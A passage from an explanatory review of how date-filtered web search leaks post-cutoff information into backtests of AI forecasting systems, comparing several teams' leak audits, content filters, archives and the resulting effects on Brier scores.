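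Two other groups checked date-limited searches. Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning*, also used Google results from Serper, to produce training data for forecasting models. Besides limiting the search by date, they dropped every result whose publication date was missing, unreadable or too late. They then sampled 200 of the model's search sessions and had another LLM read the results. No result had a date after the cutoff, but 23 sessions (11.5%) still contained later information because some pages had text newer than their date.

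Wang and colleagues used an LLM reviewer that saw neither the question nor the answer, so it could not mistake a correct forecast for a leak. It withheld 16.0% of the 302,561 pages that date-limited searches returned. That figure includes pages whose timing was unclear, so some may not have been leaks. The reviewer removed leftovers such as lists of recommended articles before judging each page, so any leaks in those lists were not counted.

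*Fenced Citation-Context Retrieval for Case Law* (2026), a paper on searching court decisions, cites the audit as evidence that leaks through date-filtered search measurably inflate forecasting scores. The experiment supports this only for questions where El Lahib and colleagues had already found a page that revealed the answer.

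## What have builders of AI forecasters found in their own search results?

Several teams that build or test AI forecasters have checked their own searches for leaks. Most of their estimates are low, at about 1% to 3% of results, but some of these rates apply only after a second filter screened the text of the results and removed suspicious ones. One team's model appeared to beat the prediction markets, but a later check showed that leaks affected more than half of the test.

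### How Bridgewater estimated its leak rate

The system that Alur and colleagues built at Bridgewater runs ten agents on each question. Each agent writes its own queries and reads the results before deciding what to search for next. The agents used two commercial search services, which the researchers identify only as Search-A and Search-B. Search-A mainly answers questions people type in ordinary language, while Search-B is meant for AI agents.

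For each query, the researchers collected the text the service returned and any passages the forecaster cited. An LLM judge decided whether this text implied knowledge from after the cutoff. The judge had the correct answer and could search the web to check when events happened. It was told to flag only clear evidence of later knowledge and not to penalise good forecasting, so it may not have flagged weak hints.

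The judge flagged 236 of 4,411 responses, or 5.35%. The researchers then checked 502 search records by hand:

| Judge's verdict | Real leak | No leak |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 9 | 412 |

Only 16 of the 81 flagged records contained a real leak, a precision of 19.8%. If the same rate held for all 236 flagged responses, about 47 of them contained real leaks.

The judge also missed 9 of the 25 real leaks in the sample, a recall of 64%. If the 47 flagged leaks are 64% of the total, there were about 73 leaks, of which the judge missed 26. Dividing 73 by 4,411 gives the published estimate of 1.65%.

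### Why the rate may be nearer 3%

Using the recall in this way is correct only if the checked sample has the same share of flagged records as the full set, and it doesn't seem to. The judge had flagged 81 of the 502 records in the sample (16%), but only 5% of all responses. A purely random sample of that size would have included about 27 flagged records.

Alur and colleagues describe the sample as random "across both flagged and unflagged items", which may mean that they deliberately included extra flagged ones. That would have been sensible, because 27 flags are too few to estimate precision well. But it would also make recall look too high, because leaks the judge caught would be more likely to be sampled than leaks it missed.

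The miss rate among unflagged records avoids this problem. People found leaks in 9 of the 421 unflagged records, or 2.1%. Applied to all 4,175 unflagged responses, that rate gives about 89 missed leaks instead of 26:

| | Published method | Using the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks that the judge flagged | 47 | 47 |
| Leaks that the judge missed | 26 | 89 |
| All leaks | 73 | 136 |
| Share of 4,411 responses | 1.65% | 3.1% |
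| Share of leaks that the judge caught | 64% | 34% |

Alur and colleagues do not make this second calculation. It assumes that the checked records were typical of their own group, flagged or unflagged. If the checked records came from a different set of searches, neither method works. The estimate is also rough because it depends on only nine missed leaks. Chance variation in that number alone could put the true rate between about 2% and 5%.

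The higher rate is still low for a single response, but each question involved many responses. Alur and colleagues don't report how many questions had at least one leak.

### Did the leaks change Bridgewater's scores?

Alur and colleagues ran two checks on whether leaks had improved their system's Brier score on ForecastBench. They left out the system's final adjustments to isolate the effect of the leaks. The score before either check was 0.1159.

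In the first check, they removed everything the judge had flagged, and the score rose (got worse) to 0.1161. They consider this a harsh test because about 80% of what they removed was harmless. In the second check, they replaced the forecast with 50% on every question with at least five flags, as if the system had no skill there. The score rose to 0.1166.

Both changes are small compared with the benefit of searching. In a separate comparison, the system's score improved by 0.0090, from 0.1230 without search to 0.1140 with its best search method. The second check took away only 0.0007.

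However, both checks could leave leaks in place. The first could remove only the leaks that the judge had caught, which were 64% of all leaks by the published estimate and about a third by the other. The second applied only to questions with more than four flags, although one revealing page can settle a forecast.

The second check also seems to have changed very little. If it used the 498-question version of ForecastBench, the 0.0007 rise in the average means the total squared error grew by about 0.35. Replacing one near-perfect forecast with 50% adds 0.25, so the check added no more error than replacing one or two such forecasts would have. Either very few questions had five flags, or the system was already doing badly on the ones that did.

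A small live test provides better evidence that the system had real skill. Every night from 15 to 21 August 2025, the researchers sampled 250 questions from prediction markets that were still open. Nobody knew the outcomes, so no page could reveal them. By 26 August, 64 of the markets had closed:

| Forecast | Brier score on 64 closed markets |
|---|---|
| System with search | 0.1002 |
| Market price | 0.1111 |
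| System without search | 0.3609 |

Without search, the system did worse than always answering 50% would have. The test therefore shows that search can help a great deal even when leaks are impossible. But 64 markets are too few to show whether the system was better than the market. These markets also all closed within days of the forecast, while many backtest questions are about events much further ahead.

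The researchers also compared the system's forecasts with prices on 1,750 markets that were still open. The mean squared difference was 0.0522 with search and 0.0910 without it. This measures agreement with the market rather than accuracy, but market prices are usually good forecasts, so the smaller difference with search also suggests that search helped.

### The model that seemed to beat the market

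The same report includes a case in which leaks ruined a test. Alur and colleagues compared several language models on a second benchmark, made by asking about 322 prediction markets at five different dates each. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which El Lahib and colleagues used in their audit, appeared to be the best:

| Forecaster | Brier score on 1,610 questions |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.1076 |
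| Market price | 0.1106 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1195 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.1242 |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | 0.1412 |

On these figures alone, a reader could conclude that a freely available model was better than the market and far better than its rivals. But when the researchers looked for leaks, they found them in 17.09% of the model's news queries, affecting 57% of the benchmark. They call the result "a mirage" and consider it virtually impossible to evaluate. (Claude Sonnet 4's score may also be too good, because its training data may include information from after the earliest question dates.)

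Alur and colleagues conclude that gpt-oss-120b was better than the other models at exploiting leaks. It may have written queries that found more leaks, or relied more heavily on the leaks it found. The high share of its queries that returned leaks points to the first explanation, but the researchers don't give comparable figures for the other models on this benchmark.

It is also unclear whether 17.09% counts every flag or only the estimated real leaks. On ForecastBench, the judge flagged 5.35% of responses, and the estimated leak rate was 1.65%. The rate for gpt-oss-120b was therefore about three times as high if 17.09% counts every flag, or about ten times as high if it counts only estimated leaks. Some of the difference could come from the questions, which were about politics, economics and AI, whereas many ForecastBench questions are about things like chess ratings and the weather.

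A low leak rate for one model on one benchmark doesn't mean another model's will be low. The model chooses the search queries, so replacing it can change which pages the search service returns, even with the same date filter.

### A content filter that never sees the question

In *OracleProto*, Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tried to remove leaks before the forecaster could read them. Their test has 300 questions that have fixed answer options and settled between March and September 2026. The forecaster can make up to four searches per attempt with Tavily, a search API for AI agents, and gets up to five results each time. It writes the query but cannot change the date limit, which the testing software sets to the day before the question's recorded settlement date.

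A second language model then reads each result's title, address, publication date and text. It is given the cutoff but not the question, the answer options or the correct answer, so it can't discard an old article just because the article made a correct prediction.

The filter must drop any result that mentions something that happened after the cutoff, or that mentions or speculates about an event scheduled for after it. It must also drop uncertain cases. If the filter gives no usable verdict after retries, the software drops the result. When no results are left, the software also deletes Tavily's summary, which could reveal what the filter removed.

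Ma and colleagues checked a random sample of 10,000 results that the filter had kept. Another model, GPT 6.1 Sol, flagged 137 of them (1.37%) as containing facts from after the cutoff, and people confirmed all 137. People also checked 1,000 of the results that the model had not flagged and found no leaks.

This is stronger evidence than a model's verdicts alone, but finding no missed leaks in 1,000 results is still compatible with a miss rate of up to about 0.3%. At 0.3%, the remaining results would contain about 30 more leaks, and the total leak rate would be about 1.7%.

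A forecaster reads several results on each attempt, so its chance of seeing at least one leak is higher than 1.37%. In a related experiment, the filter kept an average of six to eight results per attempt. If each result independently had a 1.37% chance of containing a leak, about 8% to 10% of attempts would include at least one. Not every leak would help answer the question, because the audit counted any later fact, relevant or not.

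### How scores changed without the content filter

Ma and colleagues also measured how four models performed with no search, with search limited only by date, and with search that used both the date limit and the content filter. To keep the comparison fair, they saved a pool of search results for each attempt and used it for both kinds of search. If a model repeated an earlier query, it got the saved results. For a new query, the software picked the five saved results whose wording best matched the query.

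The scores below are out of 100, and higher is better. Harder types of question count for more, and random guessing would score about 34.

| Model | No search | Date limit and content filter | Date limit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 45.5 | 56.1 | 72.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41.5 | 58.1 | 73.2 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 42.2 | 60.8 | 73.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 41.1 | 58.9 | 72.0 |

Turning off the content filter raised every model's score, by between 12.65 and 16.35 points. In the main test, which always used the filter, the best and worst of 27 model configurations were only 11.0 points apart. A researcher who compared one model's filtered score with another's unfiltered score could easily rank them in the wrong order.

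The increase may not be due entirely to leaks. The filter kept only 40% to 43% of the results, and many of those it removed may have been fair evidence, such as a match schedule or an expert's prediction. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this, but they did not audit the removed results, so nobody knows how many were real leaks.

However, the size of the increase is suspicious. The results that passed the filter improved scores by 11 to 19 points over no search, and adding back the results it had removed improved them by about as much again. Extra evidence usually helps less once a forecaster has read the main facts, so leaks probably account for a good part of the second improvement.

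### Two failures in OracleProto

One question was which book series would be nominated in 2026 for the Hugo Award for Best Series, a science fiction and fantasy prize. The cutoff was 15 April, a day before the recorded settlement date. The model GPT-OSS 120B searched for the list of nominees four times, and the filter left it with one, two, zero and one results. Those pages were mostly about the nomination rules. The model named only one of the four correct series.

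In this case, the filter mistakenly dropped a page from September 2025 as being later than April 2026. This didn't cause a leak, but it left the forecaster with less evidence than it should have had. A score from a strictly filtered backtest can therefore be too low as well as too high.

In the other failure, the cutoff was too late to exclude the answer. One question was about which drivers would finish in the top three at the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix. The recorded settlement date was 8 June, so the cutoff was 7 June, but the press reported the result on 7 June. One configuration of GPT-5.3 Codex searched for the result, found a report from that day and gave the right answer in all three attempts. Another configuration of the same model did not search and was wrong all three times.

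Here the search service and the content filter both worked correctly, since the page was from 7 June and reported nothing later. The error was in the question's recorded date, which made the cutoff a day too late. The audit would not have counted this page as a leak either, because it checked only for facts from after the cutoff. Ma and colleagues kept the question in their scores because removing questions after seeing the models' answers could bias the results.

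*Forecast-Dojo* (2026), another set of tests for AI forecasters, uses an LLM to check for this kind of problem. The LLM must flag any article dated later than two days before a question closes, and any article with an earlier date that already states the outcome. One example in its instructions is a match report whose recorded date is a day too early.

### What a second filter caught after Brave's

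BLF, the forecaster in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, searches with Brave, a search engine that offers a date filter. An LLM then reads the results and drops those that seem to contain later information. The system also limits the dates of the data its tools return, such as share-price histories, and blocks web pages that might show how a question was settled.

Kevin Murphy, who built BLF, had a different LLM review 2,272 results from one set of questions:

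| Second model's verdict | Filter kept the result | Filter dropped the result |
|---|---|---|
| No leak | 1,354 | 577 |
| Leak | 21 | 320 |

The figure usually quoted is that about 1.5% of the kept results still leaked. The table also shows roughly how much a date filter misses on its own, since the second model found leaks in 341 of the 2,272 results, or 15%. BLF's content filter removed all but 21 of these, but it also removed 577 results that the second model considered harmless.

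At least one leak remained for 14 (18%) of the 76 questions for which BLF searched the web. The share of forecasts that leaks changed may be lower, because some leaks may have been irrelevant or the forecaster may have ignored them.

No person checked these verdicts, and both models made mistakes. The content filter dropped a page about the usual weather in Dijon for mentioning June 2025, although the page contained no measurements from that month. The second model wrongly flagged a report on the conflict in Ethiopia because the page linked to an update dated three days after the cutoff, even though the link's title gave a date but no news.

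Whether a mention of the future counts as a leak depends on the filter's rules. Wang and colleagues told their reviewer that forecasts and scheduled events are legitimate and that a future date alone does not prove a leak. The reviewer could run up to two searches if the timing of an important claim was unclear. It withheld 16.0% of pages, whereas OracleProto's filter removed more than half. The two systems used different questions and searches, but the difference in rules probably explains much of the gap.

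### Checks that don't measure a date filter

In *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 61 questions with and without a content filter. Scores were 25 to 37 points lower, out of 100, with the filter on. The drop is larger than in *OracleProto*, but the unfiltered models had unrestricted access to today's web. The experiment therefore shows how much they gained from being able to look up answers, not how much later material a date filter would have let through.

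One question asked for the highest price Apple's shares would reach on 23 January 2026. The correct answer was $249.41. The model gave that figure in all three attempts without the filter, but answered $250.90, $250.92 and $252.40 with it.

This filter, which blocked a fair forecast of award nominations, has access to the answer. To check whether the filtered test was still useful, Chai and colleagues compared its scores with scores on live questions and found a strong correlation. This is good evidence that the test ranks forecasters in roughly the right order, but it doesn't prove that their scores are accurate, since leaks that helped every forecaster equally would raise their scores without changing the order.

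*The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), a study of how news affects AI forecasts, reports that none of 10,000 retrieved articles broke its cutoff. The researchers used stored news articles from Common Crawl and dated each one by when the crawler fetched it, because the publishers' own dates ranged from 1995 to 2029. Their software retrieved only articles with a crawl date before the cutoff, so the check confirms that the software worked but doesn't test the date filter of a live search engine.

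### What is known about Exa and Bing

El Lahib and colleagues tested only Google's and DuckDuckGo's date filters, and they warn that leaks on other services may be more or less common and have different causes. Nobody appears to have published a comparable independent audit of Exa's or Bing's date filter.

For *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), researchers trained a model to forecast and asked Exa for news headlines from before each forecast date. They warned that Exa might have the wrong date for an article, so they had OpenAI's o3 look for headlines that contained later information and excluded the affected questions from the test. The check was meant to clean up the test rather than to measure how often Exa's filter fails.

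Murphy briefly tried Exa, Tavily, Serper, Perplexity and AskNews before choosing Brave. He rejected each for one or more reasons, including unreliable or missing date filters, results that were too short, and cost. He doesn't say which problems Exa had, so his decision isn't evidence that its date filter was unreliable. Bridgewater's leak rates can't be applied to Exa either, because the names of the two search services they cover are secret.

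The evidence on Bing is also indirect. Paleka and colleagues include it among the search engines whose date limits they call "highly unreliable", but they support this with examples and don't give an error rate for each engine. DuckDuckGo's poor results in the audit can't show how often Bing's own filter would have failed, because DuckDuckGo may not use Bing's dates. Microsoft closed its Bing search API in 2025, so the API can no longer be tested.

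## Why do the audits differ, and how much can leaks change a score?

Audits of date-filtered search have produced figures as far apart as 71% and 1.65%, and both can be right because they count different things. El Lahib and colleagues counted questions, and found that Google returned at least one page with major evidence about the outcome for 71% of them. Alur and colleagues counted individual search responses, and estimated that 1.65% contained a leak. If a search returns 100 pages for every question and one of them leaks, 1% of the pages leak but every question has a leak.

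### What each audit counted

| Audit | Main figure | What counted as a leak | What the judge read | Results per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Lahib and colleagues (Google) | 71.0% of questions | Major evidence about the outcome | Pages, up to 7,680 tokens each | About 99 |
| Alur and colleagues | 1.65% of responses | Clear signs of knowing the outcome | Search extracts and cited passages | Not reported |
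| *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* | 1.5% of results left after a content filter | Information from after the cutoff | Search results and pages the agent opened | About 18 |
| Ma and colleagues | 1.37% of results left after a content filter | Any fact from after the cutoff | Search results | About 6 to 8 |

A single audit can also yield very different figures. In the third audit, 1.5% of the search results leaked, but they affected 18% of the 76 questions for which the agent searched the web, or 7% of all 200 questions. In the Google audit, 98.5% of questions had a leak if any later information on the topic counts, and 41.0% did if a page has to reveal the answer. None of the four audits measures the bias that Paleka and colleagues suspect in today's search rankings.

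The amount of text also matters, because longer texts have more room for leaks. The Google audit capped each page at 7,680 tokens, or roughly 30,000 characters, whereas the combined text from one search step in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* averaged about 7,600 characters. A leak in a sidebar does no harm if the forecaster sees only an extract from the main article.

The age of the questions probably explains less of the difference between the audits. In the Google audit, 58% of the pages came from questions with cutoffs in 2025, at most 13 months before the audit. Alur and colleagues ran at least some of their searches a year after their cutoff of July 2024. For Ma and colleagues, the gap between cutoff and search was at most about seven months.

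The search services also differ. In the 60-question test by Tao and colleagues, 12% of Serper's results had dates after the cutoff, despite the filter. Exa removed every result it had dated after the cutoff. It let through undated results, contrary to the wording of its specification, and these made up 61% of the results it returned. Tavily gave no dates, so nobody could check its filter.

A rough calculation makes the two best-known figures comparable. El Lahib and colleagues found an average of 2.6 pages per question that revealed the answer, across the 93 questions in their forecasting experiment. If that average holds for all 161 questions with such a page, about 420 of the 38,879 pages Google returned, or 1.1%, revealed the answer. This is close to the 1.65% that Alur and colleagues estimated and below the 3.1% implied by their miss rate. The true share may be higher, because the 93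 questions were all from 2025 and pages for older questions contained more later information.

### From leaky results to exposed questions

If each result leaks independently with probability r, a question with n results has a 1 − (1 − r)^n chance of at least one leak. The table applies this formula to both estimates of Alur and colleagues' leak rate.

| Results read per question | Exposed questions if 1.65% of results leak | Exposed questions if 3.1% leak |
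|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 27% |
| 20 | 28% | 47% |
| 50 | 56% | 79% |
| 100 | 81% | 96% |

Leaks cluster, because some topics have many pages that publishers keep updating, and several queries can lead to the same site. Suppose 1,000 questions draw ten results each, and 165 of the 10,000 results leak. These leaks expose 165 questions if no question gets more than one, but only 17 if they come in batches of ten. The formula, which treats leaks as independent, gives 153. That is near the top of this range, so the formula usually overstates the number of exposed questions.

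Two of the audits fit this pattern. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, 1.5% of results leaked and each question had about 18 results. The formula predicts that 24% of questions would be exposed to a leak, but the audit found 18%. In the Google audit, 1.1% of pages revealed the answer and each question had 99 pages. The formula predicts that 66% of questions would have at least one such page, but the audit found 41%.

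When leaks cluster on certain questions, fewer questions are exposed, but a forecaster working on an exposed question is more likely to come across a leak and to find a second page that confirms it. Clustering also makes it risky to apply a leak rate from one set of questions to another, since the second set may have more questions on topics that leak.

### From exposed questions to a score

In the experiment by El Lahib and colleagues, the forecaster scored 0.129 with pages that revealed the answer and 0.242 with clean ones. If 41% of questions scored 0.129 and the rest scored 0.242, the average would be

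0.41 × 0.129 + 0.59 × 0.242 ≈ 0.196

so leaks would improve the score by about 0.046.

This probably overstates the effect in a working system, where leaky pages are mixed with clean ones. For the questions in the experiment, Google also returned an average of 73.5 pages with no later information. A forecaster that reads ten of the 99 pages at random has about a 24% chance of seeing at least one of the 2.6 revealing ones. At that rate, only about 10% of all questions would be exposed to a revealing page, and the average score would be 0.231.

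Forecasters don't choose pages at random, though. An agent that searches repeatedly can follow up a hint from one page with a more specific query, and each new search is another chance to find a leak. Teams of agents may spread leaks further. In Alur and colleagues' system, a supervisor agent compares the forecasts of ten others and runs new searches where they disagree. If only one of the ten has read the outcome, its forecast will probably differ from the others, and the supervisor may then search for the page that leaked the outcome.

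Even a partial leak can improve a score a great deal. Zhang and Stadie (2026) give a formula for this in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*. They wrote it for outcomes a model learned from its training data, but the algebra is the same for search. If a leak moves the forecast a fraction w of the way from the value it would have had without the leak to the true outcome, the error shrinks to (1 − w) of its original size and the squared error to (1 − w)². The leak therefore removes a fraction w(2 − w) of the squared error.

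For example, a forecaster gives a 40% chance that the imaginary bridge will reopen before July, and it does. The squared error is 0.36. If a leaked hint raises the forecast to 70%, halfway to the truth, the squared error falls by 75%, to 0.09. Leaks can also reach only part of a team. If one agent in ten learns the outcome, the system takes a simple average of the ten forecasts, and the agents would otherwise have agreed, then the average moves a tenth of the way to the truth (w = 0.1) and the squared error falls by 19%.

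How much a leak improves a score also depends on how wrong the forecast would have been without it. A forecaster that already gives 95% to an event that happens has almost nothing to gain from a leak. Zhang and Stadie conclude that an average leak rate is the wrong thing to audit, because leaks improve scores most on questions with surprising outcomes. Chai and colleagues found a related pattern when they compared forecasters with and without access to today's web. Blocking leaks lowered the models' scores by 10 to 28 points out of 100 on questions with only a few possible answers, which a model can often get right without a leak. Scores fell most on open-ended and numerical questions.

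Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, measured how much leaks influence a forecast. They split a model's reasoning into separate claims and checked when each became public. They reran the model with different subsets of the claims to see how much each claim changed the prediction. On 827 questions that settled after the models' training data ended, claims that became public after the cutoff accounted for 16.7% to 18.5% of the total influence when the models used date-filtered search. Without search, the share was below 1%.

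Leaks can have a large influence without changing the score much. On another 1,942 older questions, adding a step that removed leaked claims worsened the Brier scores of three models by only 0.003 to 0.015. This tests search leaks less directly, since the models could have remembered some of the outcomes. The added step also searched for replacement evidence, which may have offset some of the loss.

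### How few leaks can change a ranking

Bridgewater's system scored 0.1076 on a set of 498 questions, and superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, scored 0.1110, only 0.0034 higher. If the system would also have scored 0.1110 without leaks, perfect answers on a fraction f of otherwise typical questions would lower its score to (1 − f) × 0.1110. This equals 0.1076 when f is about 3%, or 15 questions. If leaks moved the forecasts only halfway to the truth, it would take about 20 questions. Seven perfect answers would be enough if the system would otherwise have forecast 50% on those questions.

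This shows how sensitive the ranking is, but it isn't evidence that leaks produced the lead. In Alur and colleagues' own checks, the score changed by at most 0.0007, although those checks could have missed leaks. The researchers claim only that the system and the superforecasters are statistically indistinguishable. The p-value for the difference is 0.15, so the lead could be due to chance even if nothing leaked.

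The choice of search service can matter more than the choice of model. In the test by Tao and colleagues, switching services changed Gemini 3.8 Flash's score by up to 0.114. With date-filtered results from Tavily or Exa, it scored better than any model did with evidence recorded before the outcomes were known, and better than the prediction market. With that earlier evidence, the differences between Gemini and two of its closest rivals were not statistically significant.

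### Leaks that mislead, and leaks that help some models more

Later information can also mislead a forecaster. Suppose a leaked article from May reports a new delay in the bridge repairs, and the forecaster lowers its estimate from 40% to 10%, but the bridge reopens in June anyway. The leak has raised the squared error by 0.45, from 0.36 to 0.81. A helpful leak that raised the estimate by the same 30 points, to 70%, would have reduced the error by only 0.27.

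The experiment by El Lahib and colleagues suggests that the forecaster often failed to benefit from leaks. When it read only pages flagged as revealing the answer, its median squared error was 0.014, but the mean was 0.129. About half of the questions scored 0.014 or better, so the other half must have averaged at least 0.24, almost as bad as always answering 50%. El Lahib and colleagues suggest that the model may overreact to a single misleading or misread passage. The judge may also have flagged some pages that didn't reveal the answer.

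Leaks can change the rankings because some models gain more from them than others, as with the model that appeared to beat the market in Alur and colleagues' tests. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on the older questions, Qwen3.5-35B beat Claude Sonnet 4 by 0.012 in Brier score with date-filtered search. The two models tied once the extra step removed leaked claims.

Leaks can also hide real differences between forecasters, because those that have all read the answer tend to agree. In Ma and colleagues' comparison of four models, the best model led the worst by 4.7 points out of 100 with the content filter, but by only 1.4 with the date limit alone. Qwen 3.5 Flash dropped from second place to last, although differences this small could be due to chance.

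## Which safeguards work, and what do they cost?

Researchers can reduce leaks with little effort by rechecking the dates on each page, or rule them out by asking about events that have not happened yet. Other methods fall between these two and require more money, planning or evidence. El Lahib and colleagues recommend stronger safeguards or stored copies of old pages, but tested neither and leave comparing them to others. Wang and colleagues have since come closest to doing so, by giving eight models the same 287 questions with web search screened by an LLM, with an archive that held nothing from after the cutoff, and with both.

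### Rechecking dates and blocking sites

A simple safeguard is to download each search result, look for dates in its address, code and text, and drop the page if it seems to be from after the cutoff. This takes little effort, and it would have caught the CNN timeline with "2025/06" in its address and the CSIS missile list labelled as updated in 2023. It can't catch a page whose dates are wrong or cover only the main article, like the CFR tracker that mentioned Finland joining NATO. It can also be wrong about which dates matter, because an old article may announce a future event.

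Chai and colleagues rejected this approach for their own system because a single date can't describe a page that keeps changing. Yahoo Finance's page of historical Apple share prices, for example, has an old date in the search index, but its table runs up to the present. Cai and colleagues applied a second date check to Google's results and still found later information in 11.5% of search sessions. Dropping every undated page can also remove most of the evidence, since 61% of the results Exa returned in Tao and colleagues' test had no date.

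Researchers can block particular sites whose pages they already know will change, as Alur and colleagues did with share-price and weather pages. Wang and colleagues block 14 prediction-market sites because an agent that finds the market's price can copy it instead of making its own forecast. They check each address before and after any redirect, because a link to an unblocked address can lead to a blocked site.

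A blocklist only blocks sites that someone has already noticed return later material. It also removes those sites' old figures, which were fair evidence. The forecaster then needs another source for them, such as the date-limited share-price histories that BLF provides.

Paleka and colleagues suggest a stricter rule that allows only Wikipedia and news sites with clear, reliable dates. This would exclude pages with no obvious publication date, such as company home pages, but also company announcements, regulators' notices and specialist sites, which sometimes have the best evidence. The rule would still let in later edits to pages with reliable publication dates.

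### Using a language model to remove leaks

An LLM can read a page's text, so it can catch an updated article regardless of the date on the page. Only 1.37% of the results that Ma and colleagues' filter kept contained facts from after the cutoff date. LLM filters differ mainly in the instructions researchers give the model and in how they handle doubtful pages.

Chai and colleagues give their filter the question and the answer. It removes anything that states or strongly implies the answer, and anything with a date after the cutoff. For a question dated 17 January 2026 about a football match between Coventry and Leicester, it removed a result headed "Coventry 2-1 Leicester" and an interview from 19 January. According to Wang and colleagues, this filter lets through pages whose timing is unclear, and in one case an undated post with a price from another day misled the agent.

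Wang and colleagues' reviewer, which is shown neither the question nor the answer, withholds an entire article if it contains later information or its timing remains unclear. Deleting only the later paragraphs would keep more evidence, but the remaining text might still hint at what happened. The agent also never receives the search engine's titles and snippets, because these date from the time of the search.

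To test the reviewer's consistency, the researchers had it judge 3,087 pages twice, once with little reasoning and once with more. The verdicts agreed for 95.7% of the pages, and the review with less reasoning passed only 14 pages (0.5%) that the other flagged as leaky. But both reviews used the same model, so they could have missed the same leaks.

The review cost about $1,200 across the whole project. Storing the verdicts reduced the expense, because the reviewer had to read each page only once, however many agents found it. The loss of evidence is a bigger drawback than the expense. In a sample of 700 forecasts where agents could use both sources, the archive filled 91% of its places in the search results, but web pages that passed review filled only 66% of theirs.

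Paleka and colleagues object that removing leaky pages can itself distort a test. A filter misses some leaks, and when it catches one, it removes the whole page, including earlier text that may have pointed to the wrong answer.

For example, the imaginary article about bridge repairs originally reported, correctly, that the work was behind schedule. Suppose reading this would have lowered a forecaster's probability that the bridge would reopen before July from 50% to 30%. The bridge reopened in June, so the squared error would have been 0.49. A filter that removes the updated article leaves the probability at 50% and the error at 0.25. The forecaster has seen no later information, but it scores better because the filter removed a misleading clue that anyone could have read at the time.

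A filter can also make a score worse by discarding fair evidence, as Ma and colleagues' filter did on the Hugo Award question. So a low leak rate after filtering doesn't guarantee an accurate score.

### Recovering the old text

Paleka and colleagues' objection doesn't apply if the forecaster gets the page as it was, including its misleading clues. Wikipedia keeps every revision of an article with the time of the edit, so a program can easily request the last one from before the cutoff. Wang and colleagues do this whenever a web search returns a Wikipedia page, and they don't need to review the old revision.

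For most other sites, a web archive must have captured the page between its publication and the cutoff. A 20 March copy of the bridge article would supply the right text for a test with an April cutoff, but a first copy from July would be useless. Many pages were never archived, and some that were have no copy from the right weeks. Public archives also can't normally store the full text of paywalled articles.

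*Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) reports that Common Crawl, which publishes regular collections of web pages, is also often incomplete because important sites, including most news sources, block its crawler. The missing news is a serious problem for a forecaster.

The Wayback Machine looks up pages mainly by address, so a forecaster usually has to get the address from a live search engine first. The search engine's current ranking still affects which archived pages the forecaster reads.

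### Bench to the Future: storing pages before the outcome

Researchers can save their own copies of web pages while a question is still open. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of past questions from FutureSearch, each with tens of thousands of stored web pages. Bosse and colleagues describe the system behind it.

Collection starts when the researchers create a question or task. A program searches for background on the subject, uses the results to write more specific queries, and expands each of those in the same way. For a task about major cybersecurity incidents, it might search for ransomware attacks, data breaches, annual security reports and estimates of financial damage. Bosse and colleagues avoid using an AI agent for these searches because an agent similar to the ones under test could bias the collection. The program then downloads the pages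 it finds and stores their original code and a readable version of the text.

During a test, the agent has no access to the live web. It uses RetroSearch, a tool that imitates Google in five steps:

1. RetroSearch sends the agent's query to Google through the search service Serper.
2. It looks up the address of each result in its stored collection and in other archives, including Common Crawl.
3. It drops every result for which it can't find a stored copy.
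4. A small language model writes a new snippet from the beginning of the stored text, to replace Google's current one.
5. RetroSearch returns the remaining results in Google's usual format.

If the agent opens a result, it gets the stored copy. According to FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026), the server enforces each question's own cutoff, regardless of what the agent requests.

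This keeps later text away from the forecaster, but a live Google search still orders the results, so some ranking bias can remain. Bosse and colleagues assume the effect is minimal. FutureSearch still lists the same five steps on its current evaluations page. Wang and colleagues add that the same query can return different results in different runs, so nobody can repeat a test exactly.

Wildman and colleagues report results comparable to those of live forecasts, and FutureSearch reports that its backtests rank forecasters in much the same order as live questions do. Like Chai and colleagues' comparison with live scores, this evidence supports the ranking of systems more than their scores.

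The main drawback is that researchers must start collecting pages for a question before it settles. A collection also loses its value when new models learn the outcomes in training. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second edition has 1,417 questions from October 2025, with about 10,100 stored pages for each. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data run to January 2026, already seemed to use later knowledge when it answered them.

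For the third edition, FutureSearch tested whether Claude Opus 5 had memorized any outcomes from its training data, which runs up to May 2026. The model got none of five hard-to-guess outcomes from that month right, including the winners of the Kentucky Derby and the Eurovision Song Contest. Its lead over other models was also smaller on questions that settled within days of its training cutoff than on those that settled six weeks later. Both results suggest that it was not relying on memory.

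A stored collection may also lack the decisive fact. On 89 of 200 hard questions, Claude Opus 4.6 leaned towards the wrong outcome in all eight attempts. Liptay and colleagues can't tell whether the collection lacked the key information, the forecast was too hard for the model, or the outcome was surprising.

Each forecast costs about $1 with a leading model, so one pass over the 1,907 questions then in the third edition cost about $2,000. This is the cost of running the agent, which would also be necessary in a live test.

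### News archives with their own search

A fixed news archive can replace both live pages and live ranking. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, used Common Crawl's news collection to build a forecaster called OpenForecaster. The collection comes in monthly files that don't change. OpenForecaster finds relevant passages with an embedding model, which represents passages with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers. It searches only articles from at least a month before the question's resolution date.

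Chandak and colleagues describe the dates in this collection as accurate. That is safe to say of the capture dates, since Common Crawl records when it fetches each page, but not of the publication dates that news sites supply. *The Corroboration Illusion* also used Common Crawl's news and relied on capture dates for this reason. Wang and colleagues use capture dates too.

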